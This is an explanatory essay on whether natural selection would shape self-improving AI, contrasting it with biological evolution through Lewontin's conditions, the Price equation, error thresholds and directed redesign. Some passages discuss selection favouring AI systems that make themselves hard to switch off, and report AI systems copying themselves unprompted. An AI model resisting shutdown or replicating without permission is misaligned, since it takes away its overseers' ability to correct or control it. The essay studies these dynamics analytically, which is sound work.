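# Whether natural selection would constrain a self-improving AI, and how self-modification differs from biological evolution

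## What natural selection requires and what a self-improving AI is

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some inherited variants leave more copies than others without anyone choosing which. It explains why living things are good at surviving and reproducing. Every animal dies, so its traits last only if its offspring carry them, and the lineages that failed to pass theirs on have disappeared. A computer program can last without leaving descendants. It runs for as long as someone or something keeps it running, and its owner can stop it, store it and restart it ten years later. A self-improving AI is a program that changes its own design or designs the system that replaces it. Would natural selection act on such a program, and if so, how would it affect the program's goals?

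Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, an early essay on man-made organisms, note that mules are alive but cannot reproduce. Whatever made a particular mule strong or patient is lost when it dies. A program that also cannot reproduce can stay in use for decades, as long as someone finds it useful enough to pay for the electricity.

Early forms of programs that redesign themselves already exist. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, describe recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Their 2026 paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, gives two examples. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents edit their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes. AIDE², an AI research agent, also rewrites and tests its own code.

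### Lewontin's three conditions

The most commonly cited statement of what selection needs is the work of the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles, here with an example of each from biology and from software:

1. **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ. Two strains of bacteria in one flask may differ in how long a cell takes to divide. Two web browsers may differ in speed, or in which pages they can display.
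2. **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects reproduction. The daughters of a fast-dividing cell divide fast too. Programmers write the next version of a browser by altering the code of the last one.
3. **Differences in reproduction.** Some variants leave more descendants than others. The fast strain comes to fill the flask. Users download Chrome and abandon Internet Explorer, until Microsoft stops issuing new versions of it.

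The browser example comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which applies the same three conditions to AI in arguing that competition will favour selfish systems.

The list requires neither genes nor a shortage of anything. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of chromosomes, other parts of the cell or culture. The Price equation, the general formula for how the average of a trait changes, also contains no biology. Darwin allowed that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought even with no rival nearby, and Lewontin's bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After ten hours, the fast strain has doubled 30 times and the slow one 20 times, so a flask that began with equal numbers holds about a thousand fast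 cells for every slow one, although neither strain harmed the other. By the same arithmetic, one kind of AI could become the most common kind without defeating or displacing anything.

The inheritance condition can fail even when parents pass on their genes. In some species, an animal does best when it carries two different versions of a certain gene, but its offspring receive a reshuffled pair, so the fittest parents do not reliably have the fittest offspring. Lewontin observed that once a population has settled into such a balance, fitness no longer correlates between parent and offspring. Selection then changes the population no further, even though its members still vary widely and differ widely in how much they reproduce. The condition can also fail for software. If a program is widespread because its maker paid to have it installed on every new phone, its successor gets that advantage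 only if the maker keeps paying.

Philosophers of biology have kept revising the formula. Lewontin called the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient in a 1985 restatement, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, offers two new formulations to replace the traditional summary. The 1970 version is good enough for deciding whether selection could act on AI at all.

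In the browser case, people decided which variant spread. This is usually called artificial selection, the process by which breeders made dairy cows. Computer viruses look closer to natural selection, since no one picks which disks they land on. Even so, Farmer and Belin concluded that the viruses of their day "do not evolve naturally". The viruses copied themselves well enough but lacked useful variation, because a random change to a virus's code almost always broke it. New strains appeared mainly because human programmers wrote them.

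Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, think that present AI systems increasingly meet the three conditions, because AI models multiply when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Inheritance is the condition most open to doubt once systems start to redesign themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects that an advanced AI may design a descendant that has little in common with it after a single generation. Hendrycks counters that selection needs only some similarity between one version and the next, however fast the versions follow one another. Both can be right, because selection on a trait requires only that descendants resemble their parents in that trait. A successor might keep its parent's goal even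 if all of the code is new, and a small change to the code might be enough to give it a different goal.

### Changing, improving and copying

Fitness here is the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves. It differs from strength, intelligence or quality, so a mediocre program that ships with every printer is much fitter than a brilliant one that nobody runs twice. Harris measures an AI's fitness by the computing resources that people choose to give its descendants, which makes explicit that people, for now, determine its reproductive success.

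A lineage is a system together with all its descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* credits the philosopher David Hull with the view that lineages are usually the things that evolve as a result of selection. An individual animal keeps the genes it was born with, but a single installation of a self-modifying program could change as much in a year as a line of animals does over many generations. Whether yesterday's version was the parent of today's or the same individual at a younger age is therefore partly a matter of convention. Either way, if each new version overwrites the old one, only one system exists at a time, and it has nothing to out-reproduce.

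Three further terms are easy to run together.

- **Self-modification** is a system's changing its own code, weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) or goals, or its designing the system that replaces it. The change can be modest. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a paper on AI systems that redesign themselves, counts changes to an agent's prompts, tools and workflow, and does not require the agent to rewrite its weights.
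- **Self-improvement** is self-modification that raises performance by some measure. The measure has to come from somewhere, and an improvement by one measure can be a loss by another.
- **Self-replication** is a system's producing a working copy of itself without a person doing the copying.

Self-replication, self-modification and self-improvement can each happen without the others, except that self-improvement requires self-modification by definition. The program that spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, in the autumn of 1988 replicated so effectively that, as Farmer and Belin recount, it brought computing at many major universities and national laboratories to a standstill, but it did not get better at anything. An agent that rewrites its own instructions and becomes slower has modified itself without improving or replicating. An agent that edits its code in place,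 on one machine, and passes more tests each month has improved without replicating.

The exception is self-improvement without self-modification, which the definition above rules out. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* uses "self-improvement" more broadly, for any iterative process in which a system improves its own future performance. In that sense, a program that saves the answers to problems it has solved and looks them up later improves itself without changing its design.

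Ordinary deployment falls under none of the three. When a company puts the same model on ten thousand servers, its engineers make the copies, not the model. But Lewontin's conditions require only that different variants be copied at different rates. Selection can therefore occur no matter who makes the copies, though who makes them strongly affects which variants spread.

### Three questions that look like one

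People who ask whether evolution would shape a self-improving AI are usually asking at least one of three questions, and answering one does not answer the other two.

Whether a self-improving AI is under pressure to reproduce depends more on its surroundings than on its inner workings. "Pressure" is a slightly misleading word, because selection changes the proportions of a population and doesn't push on the individual. A system that leaves no copies is just absent from the later population. Selection requires that there are several such systems, that they differ in ways their successors inherit, and that those differences affect how many copies come to exist. An AI could improve itself many times in surroundings where none of these conditions hold.

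Even if a self-improving AI does not need natural selection to get better, it may still be subject to it. In wild animals, selection turns blind mutation into good design, and a competent designer could plausibly do without it. Farmer and Belin illustrate this by reworking the giraffe story associated with Lamarck, the pre-Darwinian naturalist. In Lamarck's version, a giraffe stretches its neck and passes the stretch on to its offspring. Farmer and Belin's giraffe realises that longer necks would be good for its offspring and does the genetic engineering. But selection also happens to any population that meets the conditions, whether or not anyone wants it. Two lineages of superbly designed AI systems could still leave different numbers of copies.

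An AI could come to act as if it had a drive to survive or to copy itself in three ways. A designer might write the drive in. The system might work out that it has to keep running to finish whatever else it is doing, which would make survival an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps with something else, rather than a final goal, pursued for its own sake. Or selection might leave behind the systems that happen to behave as if they had such a drive.

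An experiment that Lewontin describes shows that this last route can work without any inner drive. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutant molecules, some of which were copied faster than the original under particular conditions. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for the original, while without the chemical both doubled every minute. Under the right conditions such a mutant takes over the tube, though none of the molecules has a drive to do anything. Lo and Zhao make the same point about AI in their paper on coevolution, arguing that systems whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common without anyone intending to reproduce.

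So being good at getting copied is separate from wanting to be copied. A translation program that millions of people install gets copied widely but doesn't want anything. The fact that selection acts on an AI is therefore not enough to show that it has a survival instinct, and an AI that nobody gave such an instinct may still be subject to selection.

### Two senses of "constrain"

The claim that selection would constrain a self-improving AI can also mean two things, and one is much stronger than the other.

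On the strong reading, selection removes systems that do not favour their own persistence. Operators switch off an AI that is indifferent to being switched off and never restart it, while an AI that makes itself hard to remove stays. After enough rounds, most of the systems still running are hard to remove. The argument needs a population, repeated losses and, above all, an environment in which resisting removal helps a system survive. If operators deliberately scrap systems that resist them, selection produces docile systems instead, much as generations of farmers have produced docile cattle.

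The weaker reading is that selection limits which goals can last without dictating any particular one. If an AI could adopt any final goal, the goal of shutting down at once would not last, and the goal of spending every available resource on fireworks would last only until the resources ran out. But the AI could prove theorems, run a hospital or collect stamps indefinitely, as long as it also kept itself supplied or people found it worth supplying. Selection therefore still leaves an enormous range of final goals, most of which don't include survival.

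Part of this limit would hold even for a solitary AI, because a goal that leads an AI to delete that goal will vanish. This is a matter of stability rather than natural selection, since a single system with no variants or descendants fails Lewontin's conditions. Natural selection occurs when several systems have different goals and those goals affect how many copies of each system exist.

### From Butler to the present dispute

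The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He predicted that machines would one day dominate the world, even though they depended on people to reproduce. In an essay that circulated as a Los Alamos report in 1990 and appeared in a book the following year, Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years and thought that control over their evolution could pass from people to the organisms themselves.

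The current dispute is about how close that handover is. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. It distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment does the selecting. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, because everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction. He repeated the argument in a commentary for the same journal as the original paper. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, and that AI systems have already copied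 themselves without explicit prompting.

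## How selection changes a population and when it has no effect

Lewontin's conditions settle whether selection can act on a population at all. They leave open how fast it acts, and whether something else undoes its effect just as fast. Biologists work this out with the Price equation, which George Price derived after earlier careers in chemistry and science journalism. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads:

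change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any trait with a numerical value, such as a bird's wing length or the number of seconds a program takes to start. Relative fitness, *w*, is an individual's number of descendants divided by the population's average. Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average over all parents.

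Gardner calls Cov(*w*, *z*) the selection term. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. It is zero when all individuals have the same amount of the trait, when they all leave the same number of descendants, or when the trait and the number of descendants are uncorrelated. The transmission term, E(*w* Δ*z*), covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring, whether from mutation or deliberate redesign.

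If half of a population of 200 has fitness 1.0, the other half has fitness 1.1, and offspring always match their parents, the less fit 100 leave 100 offspring and the fitter 100 leave 110. The fitter type grows from 50% to 52.4% of the population in one generation. If nothing interferes, it reaches 99% after about 48 generations.

If 5% of the fitter type's offspring revert to the ordinary type, an average of 104.5 of the 110 offspring keep the advantage, and they make up 49.8% of the new population. Selection raises the fitter type's share by 2.4 percentage points, but reversion lowers it by 2.6. The fitter type still leaves 10% more offspring than the ordinary type, but its share slowly shrinks until gains and losses balance at 45%. If 10% revert, the fitter type dies out, because each member leaves an average of only 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 offspring of its own type.

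The Price equation is an identity, so it follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any population. Critics have therefore compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner accepts the comparison but thinks the answer is useful to anyone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. The equation defines selection but doesn't forecast anything by itself. To forecast whether AI systems will come to favour their own survival, we would need to know how strongly that tendency correlates with being copied and how reliably successors keep it.

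If the trait *z* is fitness itself and offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term disappears, and average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. In the example without reversion, the average is 1.05 and the variance 0.0025, so the average rises by 0.0024. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. Harris derives this result, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, as the special case of the Price equation without mutation. *The Price Equation Program* explains that the theorem, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930, concerns only the part of the change that selection causes and offspring inherit. Mutation can outweigh that part, as reversion did above, so the theorem doesn't prove that evolution always makes populations fitter, though it is often remembered that way.

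### How much a lineage can inherit

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen applied the same balance to long molecules. Suppose that a sequence has *L* units and that each copying of a unit goes wrong with probability *u*. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*) multiplied by itself *L* times. If the best sequence reproduces σ times as fast as all the others, it survives only if σ times that chance is greater than 1. For small error rates, this comes to

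*L* < ln σ / *u*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The limit is the error threshold. With a tenfold advantage and a 1% error rate, selection can maintain about 230 units. Raising the advantage from tenfold to a thousandfold only triples the length, to about 690, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten.

These numbers were a problem for theories of the origin of life. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives the usual estimate that an error rate of 1%, which is optimistic for the first replicating molecules, allows about 100 units, enough to encode a protein fragment of 33 amino acids. An enzyme that copies more accurately needs a longer gene, which can't be maintained unless copying is already more accurate. Harmless errors raise the limit somewhat. By the formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA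 evolution*, it rises from 230 units to about 460 if half of all possible changes do no damage.

A one-terabyte program has eight trillion bits. If every bit mattered and the program had a tenfold advantage, selection could preserve it only if fewer than about three bits in ten trillion were copied wrongly. No known organism copies its DNA that accurately, but a computer can, by comparing each copy with the original and redoing any that differ.

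Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, argue that selection continues beyond the threshold but favours different sequences. In one of their examples, the best sequence has 20 units and reproduces at rate 10, while its mutants reproduce at rate 2. At a 5% error rate, the best sequence makes perfect copies of itself at an effective rate of 3.6, which is higher than the mutants' rate. At 8%, its effective rate falls to 1.9, and the mutants outcompete it. The mutants reproduce no faster than before, but further errors merely turn one mutant into another that reproduces equally well.

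Biologists call this survival of the flattest. The name refers to a map on which height is fitness and distance is the number of mutations. A fast but fragile design sits on a narrow peak, so most of its mutated offspring are much less fit, while a slower design on a broad plateau has offspring that mostly still work.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested the idea with small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. The experimenters let each of 40 ancestors evolve twice, once at a low mutation rate and once at a rate four times as high. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the low-mutation line copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its partner. When these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower program won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

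*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) reports the same reversal in two populations of a real virus. The faster population outcompeted the slower one under ordinary conditions. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, the slower population did better as the dose rose and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A typical harmful mutation reduced the fast virus's fitness by about 44% and the slow one's by about 6%.

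By analogy, an AI design that still works after a clumsy revision might outlast a faster one that breaks. Harris doubts that the result applies directly to AI, because his version assumes that a mutation is as likely as its reverse. An AI that designs its successor makes changes in one direction and has no reason to return to an earlier program.

### Competition is not enough

Perry Metzger argued that there will be selection pressure as long as resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. He compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes him in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) and asks in reply how much selection pressure there would be.

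Corporations compete for limited resources, sometimes spin off smaller companies, and often go bankrupt. But a spin-off doesn't inherit its parent's chief executive, and after a few generations little of the original company's character remains. By Yudkowsky's figures, DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can selection build another adaptation that depends on it. Corporations have had perhaps ten generations, so any intricate features they have must come mainly from the people who designed them.

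Yudkowsky also gives the example of stars. A star that explodes early is less likely to be visible at any given time, so the stars we see are a selected sample. But long-lived stars don't pass their longevity on to new stars, so astronomers don't expect stars to contain organs that evolved to keep them burning. Removing the short-lived members of a group once, without copying the rest, can't build up complicated features.

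He then considers nanodevices, hypothetical machines of molecular size that build copies of themselves. They could copy digital instructions accurately for thousands of generations, which could allow them to evolve. Yudkowsky cites a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to prevent this by encrypting the instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. A device with a copying error would then fail instead of producing a slightly different descendant. Some errors could still pass from parent to offspring outside the instructions, as when a badly assembled robot arm assembles another arm with the same fault. Such a fault would rarely help, and the helpful one Yudkowsky imagines only cuts the time per copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999.

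An advantage that small would have almost no time to make a difference. A population that started with one device weighing a trillionth of a gram and doubled every 1,000 seconds would match the mass of the Earth after about 132 doublings, or a day and a half. By then, the faster line would be ahead by less than one part in a million. Once the material ran out, births would stop, and so would selection. Yudkowsky concludes that limited resources are not enough for selection to continue, because much of the population also has to die, over and over, to make room for newcomers.

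His full list of requirements is much stricter than Lewontin's. Individuals must differ substantially in their traits and in how much they reproduce, and the traits must stay correlated with reproduction and pass accurately down many generations. Newcomers must also frequently make up a large part of the population. If these conditions hold for long enough, selection can produce complex adaptations.

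That last phrase limits what the essay shows. One reader objected in the comments that selection can do serious damage without producing anything complex. Suppose each nanodevice contains a circuit that stops it from replicating after a while, and one device loses the circuit through a mutation. Its descendants never stop replicating. This takes only one mutation and one round of selection, since the difficult engineering was already done. The objection is stronger for AI, where designers supply the complexity. Picking one lineage out of a thousand provides only about ten bits of information, which is far too little to specify a working program but plenty to favour programs that make extra copies of themselves.

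### The case for exempting an AI

Yudkowsky was writing about companies and molecular machines, but similar reasoning supports the view that an AI in an artificial environment of servers and backups would not be subject to selection for reproduction. The argument has three premises.

1. **An AI need not reproduce to persist.** Engineers, or the AI itself, can repair it and move it to new hardware.
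2. **There may be only one of it.** A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it. No competitor's descendants could outnumber it.
3. **Computers can check digital copies for errors.** If every copy has the same traits, no trait can spread at another's expense.

If these conditions hold, natural selection has no effect. Selection gave animals the urge to mate and to protect their young, but an AI would have such urges only if they came from somewhere else.

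An AI can persist without reproducing, and persistence is itself a form of fitness. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines an individual's fitness as its number of offspring after some period, plus one if the individual is still alive. An AI that never fails and never copies itself therefore has a fitness of exactly 1. If a thousand such systems start alongside a single AI of a kind that doubles in number every year, then after ten years there are 1,024 of the copying kind, and they are the majority. The original thousand are all still running, and they are threatened only if the copying systems compete with them for the same computers.

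Selection can also act where nothing reproduces. Suppose that half of a group of AI systems have a 10% chance of permanent shutdown each year and the other half have a 1% chance. After twenty years, 87% of the survivors belong to the more durable half. As with Yudkowsky's stars, selection has changed which systems exist without producing any new way to survive. An artificial environment that removes the pressure to reproduce can therefore still favor systems that last.

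The singleton premise is stronger, because covariance across a population of one is always zero. All change then comes through the transmission term, from what the system does to itself, so selection doesn't constrain the system or protect it from its own mistakes. Harris gives the example of a line of programs in which each designs exactly one successor. The line's fitness can follow any path, including a steady decline to zero, because there is no fitter line to replace it.

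But a single system can contain a population that selection acts on. Gardner distinguishes the unit of selection, the thing that varies and reproduces, from the arena of selection, the set of such things. A worldwide AI could be a single decision-maker and still consist of millions of programs. If it gave more computing power to the programs that did well on some measure, they would be the units and the AI would be the arena. Cells within one animal can also compete, and Tejero and colleagues note that biologists have applied Eigen's model to cancer. A singleton has no external rivals by definition, but whether its parts compete with each other depends on how well it controls them.

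Error checking prevents accidental changes well enough for the argument. Some of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether a simple checksum, a short number computed from the instructions, would work as well as encryption. One suggested that a fault in the checking routine could leave a mutant that still works, whereas a fault in the decryption routine would leave a device unable to read its instructions. Another expected unencrypted devices to outcompete encrypted ones, since they don't spend effort on decryption and can adapt when conditions change.

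The larger difficulty is that a self-improving AI changes on purpose. A checksum can confirm that a copy matches an approved original, but it can't prevent anyone from approving a different original. Two laboratories could start with the same program, never make a copying error, and still have quite different programs a year later because each had improved its own. An AI that only made exact copies of itself would satisfy the premise about copying, but it would no longer be improving itself.

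### No variation or no inheritance

Selection has no lasting effect on a population in two cases. If every system is a perfect copy of a single original, the selection term is zero because nothing varies. If each generation is completely redesigned, the systems may vary enormously and selection may be strong every time, but its effects don't accumulate. In the example of the two types, if a coin toss rather than the parent determines each successor's type, selection raises the fitter type's share from 50% to 52.4% in each generation and the coin toss returns it to 50%, so the share is still 50% after a thousand generations.

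Perfect copying prevents selection only if the population starts out uniform. If two rival designs already exist, checking copies for errors would make selection more effective, because error-free copying creates exactly the conditions of Fisher's theorem and the fitter design takes over as fast as its advantage allows.

Redesign frees a trait from selection only if it scrambles that trait, and it may leave an AI's goal intact. Harris calls a trait heritable if every successor that a program with the trait could produce also has it. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems has an obvious reason to build a successor with the same goal, but much less reason to keep its file formats.

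The goal need not be inherited perfectly either. Suppose systems with a certain goal leave σ times as many successors as systems without it. By the reasoning behind the error threshold, the goal stays in the population if its copying fidelity (the probability that a successor keeps it) is above 1/σ. The fidelity must exceed about 91% if the goal increases the number of successors by 10%, and 50% if it doubles that number.

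Selection can act on a small inherited part of a system even when the rest starts afresh, as an experiment with neural networks shows. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained each network to recognise handwritten digits and to copy a 100-bit string that encoded its own design. Networks that recognised digits better had more offspring, and mistakes in copying the string were the mutations. Offspring inherited the network's layout and training settings but had to learn their weights from scratch. The population of 1,000 still adapted over 6,000 generations. One inherited setting, about the closest thing to a goal that such a simple system can have, determined how a network's training was divided between accurate copying and recognising digits.

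Selection can also spread a goal that contributes nothing to being copied. The selection term measures how strongly a goal is associated with being copied, whatever the cause. If the fastest programs on the market are copied most, and they happen to come from a line that also has the goal of collecting stamps, that goal spreads along with speed as long as successors inherit both.

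## How designing a successor differs from mutation and selection

Mutation and selection improve a population by trial and error, whereas an AI that designs its successor makes a change because it expects the change to help. A proof, a test or a person's judgment can then determine whether the change is kept. In wild animals, survival determines this. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because biology has partial versions of nearly everything a designer does.

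### Where changes come from

*Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* summarises Darwin's model as one in which variation arises without foresight. Exposure to an antibiotic, for example, doesn't steer a bacterium's mutations towards the ones that would save it. A designer instead supplies directed variation, meaning changes that a person or program proposes because they are expected to help.

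Some mutations are more likely than others. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* estimates that 500 different mutations would each let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* colonise the surface of a liquid, where it gets more oxygen. These mutations lie in 16 genes, with between 2 and 120 in each. Hotspots where mutations are especially common bias evolution towards certain genes.

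Selection can even bias mutation towards useful changes. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made lineages of the same bacterium switch repeatedly between forming a mat on the surface and not forming one. Each switch required a new mutation. When a lineage failed to produce one in time, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a lineage that had succeeded. In one of the four populations, each made up of eight lineages, the share of lineages that died out at each switch eventually fell from 26% to 10%.

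The improvement came from seven DNA letters near the start of one gene. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven letters garbles the rest of the gene and disables it. Losing the extra copy restores the gene. DNA copying tends to slip where a sequence repeats, and it slips more often as the number of repeats grows. The mutation rate at this spot rose about 10,000-fold, but the rate across the rest of the genome didn't change.

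Two of the other populations evolved a cruder solution. They lost DNA repair genes, which raised their mutation rates across the genome by a factor of 300 or more. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* describes how, in bacteria that infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, strains with high mutation rates accumulate damage over time and become worse at competing.

Evolvability is the ability to produce useful inherited variation. Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence that selection could favour it directly. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a later review, describes the work of Barnett and colleagues as the first real-time demonstration of such selection.

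The bacteria still had no foresight. The experimenters alternated the same two conditions for three years and removed the lineages that coped badly. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) gives the conventional view that selection can't produce adaptations to an environment that a population has not yet encountered. Engineers can design for such an environment, as they did when they built a spacecraft to land on the Moon before anyone had been there.

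Harris points out that nearly all possible programs crash or get stuck in an endless loop, so an AI that picked its successor's code at random would almost never get one that worked. Directed variation, in which the designer makes changes it expects to help, improves the odds but doesn't guarantee that a change will help. How much it improves them depends on how well the designer understands the system.

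### How far one step can go

Most mutations change little, and those that change a lot are usually harmful. A redesign can change much more at once. For example, an AI could replace its whole memory system and every part that relies on it in a single version.

Large steps do happen in biology. *Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist* describes an experiment in which one mutation turned a common gut bacterium into a beneficial partner of an insect. Bacteria also take up whole genes from other lineages, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to an AI incorporating existing code it finds. In both cases the borrowed part already worked elsewhere, so a large change is much less likely to be fatal.

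Selection has more trouble reaching a better design when an intermediate step is worse. Suppose a bacterium needs two mutations to digest a new food. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at any division, and the first one alone slows growth by 10%. Selection keeps removing cells with only the first mutation, so they level off at about one in 100,000. A population of a billion then contains about 10,000 such cells, and a cell with both mutations appears about once every 100 generations. A population of a million contains only about ten, so a cell with both appears about once every 100,000 generations.

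An engineer can make two changes at once when either alone would make the design worse but both together would improve it. A programmer can also take a program apart, leave it unusable for three months and release only the finished version. But this advantage disappears if an evaluator tests every intermediate version and rejects any that scores lower than the one before.

Earlier mutations can also make later changes possible without being harmful themselves. *Research highlights for issue 3* (Koskella, 2014) describes Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, in which populations that already had certain "potentiating" mutations repeatedly followed the same path when researchers replayed their evolution. This shows how much a later step can depend on earlier ones, but not that the populations passed through a worse design.

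### How changes are tested

Natural selection tests the whole organism in the environment where it lives, and the criterion is reproduction itself rather than a proxy for it. But the test is slow, and luck affects the result. In the standard model, a new mutation that gives its carriers 10% more offspring still dies out about 82% of the time, because its first few carriers happen not to pass it on.

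A designer can test a change before anything depends on it. Engineers can check one component in seconds, run the same test a thousand times to average out luck, and discard a fatal design without losing a working system. But a test usually measures something other than what the designer ultimately wants. For example, a program can pass every test of its arithmetic and still give users bad advice.

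Tests are also poor at finding rare failures. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to evaluate increasingly complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have a 99% chance of missing the failure. Natural selection doesn't remove such a flaw in advance either, but some members of a varied population may lack it, while exact copies of a program all share it.

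### What descendants inherit

An animal passes on its genes but, for the most part, not what it learned. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and it does occur in a limited form. Some effects of a parent's experience reach its offspring without changing the DNA sequence, but *Epigenetic–Genetic Coupling and Understanding the Molecular and Cellular Basis of Lamarckian Inheritance* reports that those passed down the male line fade by the fifth or sixth generation.

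Learning can also affect genes indirectly. Suppose some birds learn to open a new kind of nut. Birds whose genes help them learn the trick quickly eat better and leave more offspring, so after many generations their descendants may hardly need to learn it. This is the Baldwin effect, which *Instrumental succession* distinguishes from Lamarckian inheritance because the learned skill itself never enters the genes.

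Culture is a much bigger exception. *Disentangling the schema turn* (2025) quotes the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who described a series of major transitions in how information passes between generations, from the first replicating molecules to language. Students can learn calculus instead of rediscovering it, although learning it still takes each of them years.

A neural network's weights are a file, so an AI's successor can start with everything the old version learned, without relearning it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release for *Evolvable AI*, lists this among the ways AI could evolve faster than living things. Not every new network inherits weights, however. Shvartzman and Ram's digit-reading networks had to learn theirs from scratch.

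A designer can also rebuild the machinery of inheritance. The mathematician John von Neumann described a self-reproducing machine with a core that builds and copies, and a blueprint of the whole machine. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that random damage to the blueprint of the core leaves the offspring sterile or dead, while a change to an extra module can pass to later generations. An engineer could redesign the core deliberately and keep the old one until the new one worked. Biological evolution can also change this machinery over long periods, and Watson and colleagues stress that the mechanisms of variation, selection and inheritance have themselves evolved.

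### How long a generation takes and what happens to failures

In Lo and Zhao's terms, a generation of AI is one cycle of improving a model or agent. Rewriting an agent's instructions may take minutes, but training a large model from scratch can take months, while a fast-growing bacterium divides every 20 minutes. *Emerging Research Topics in the Vibrionaceae and the Squid–Vibrio Symbiosis* notes that short doubling times and large populations let researchers watch microbes adapt. A designer's main advantage is therefore that it may need far fewer generations.

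An AI designing its successor can also use the results of failed attempts. In evolution, a lineage that dies out leaves no record of what was wrong with it, so the same harmful mutation can arise again and selection has to remove it again. A genome does preserve some history, as the repeated letters in the experiment by Barnett and colleagues did, but only through the lineages that survived.

Programs can also keep a record of failed attempts. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* describes an evolutionary algorithm that stores its earlier trials and trains a neural network on them after each generation. The network then proposes the next candidates, and users can steer it towards chosen traits. On a larger scale, Lo and Zhao recount that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations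 of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents tried different approaches in parallel, shared their findings as they worked, and reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours.

### A model of three kinds of evolution

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Lo and Zhao, uses a mathematical model to compare how fast adaptation could be under three kinds of evolution. The model leaves out most of the biology above so that all three can be put on the same scale.

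Imagine birds that nest either in a valley or on a hill. In a dry year, only the valley nests succeed. In a wet year, floods destroy them and only the hill nests succeed. Each successful bird leaves *m* offspring. If *p* is the chance of a dry year and *f* is the inherited chance that a bird nests in the valley, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

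where log is the natural logarithm. The rate is highest when *f* = *p*. If 80% of years are dry, the best lineage has 80% of its birds in the valley. A lineage with every bird in the valley would grow faster in most years, but the first wet year would wipe it out.

Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its growth regret:

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

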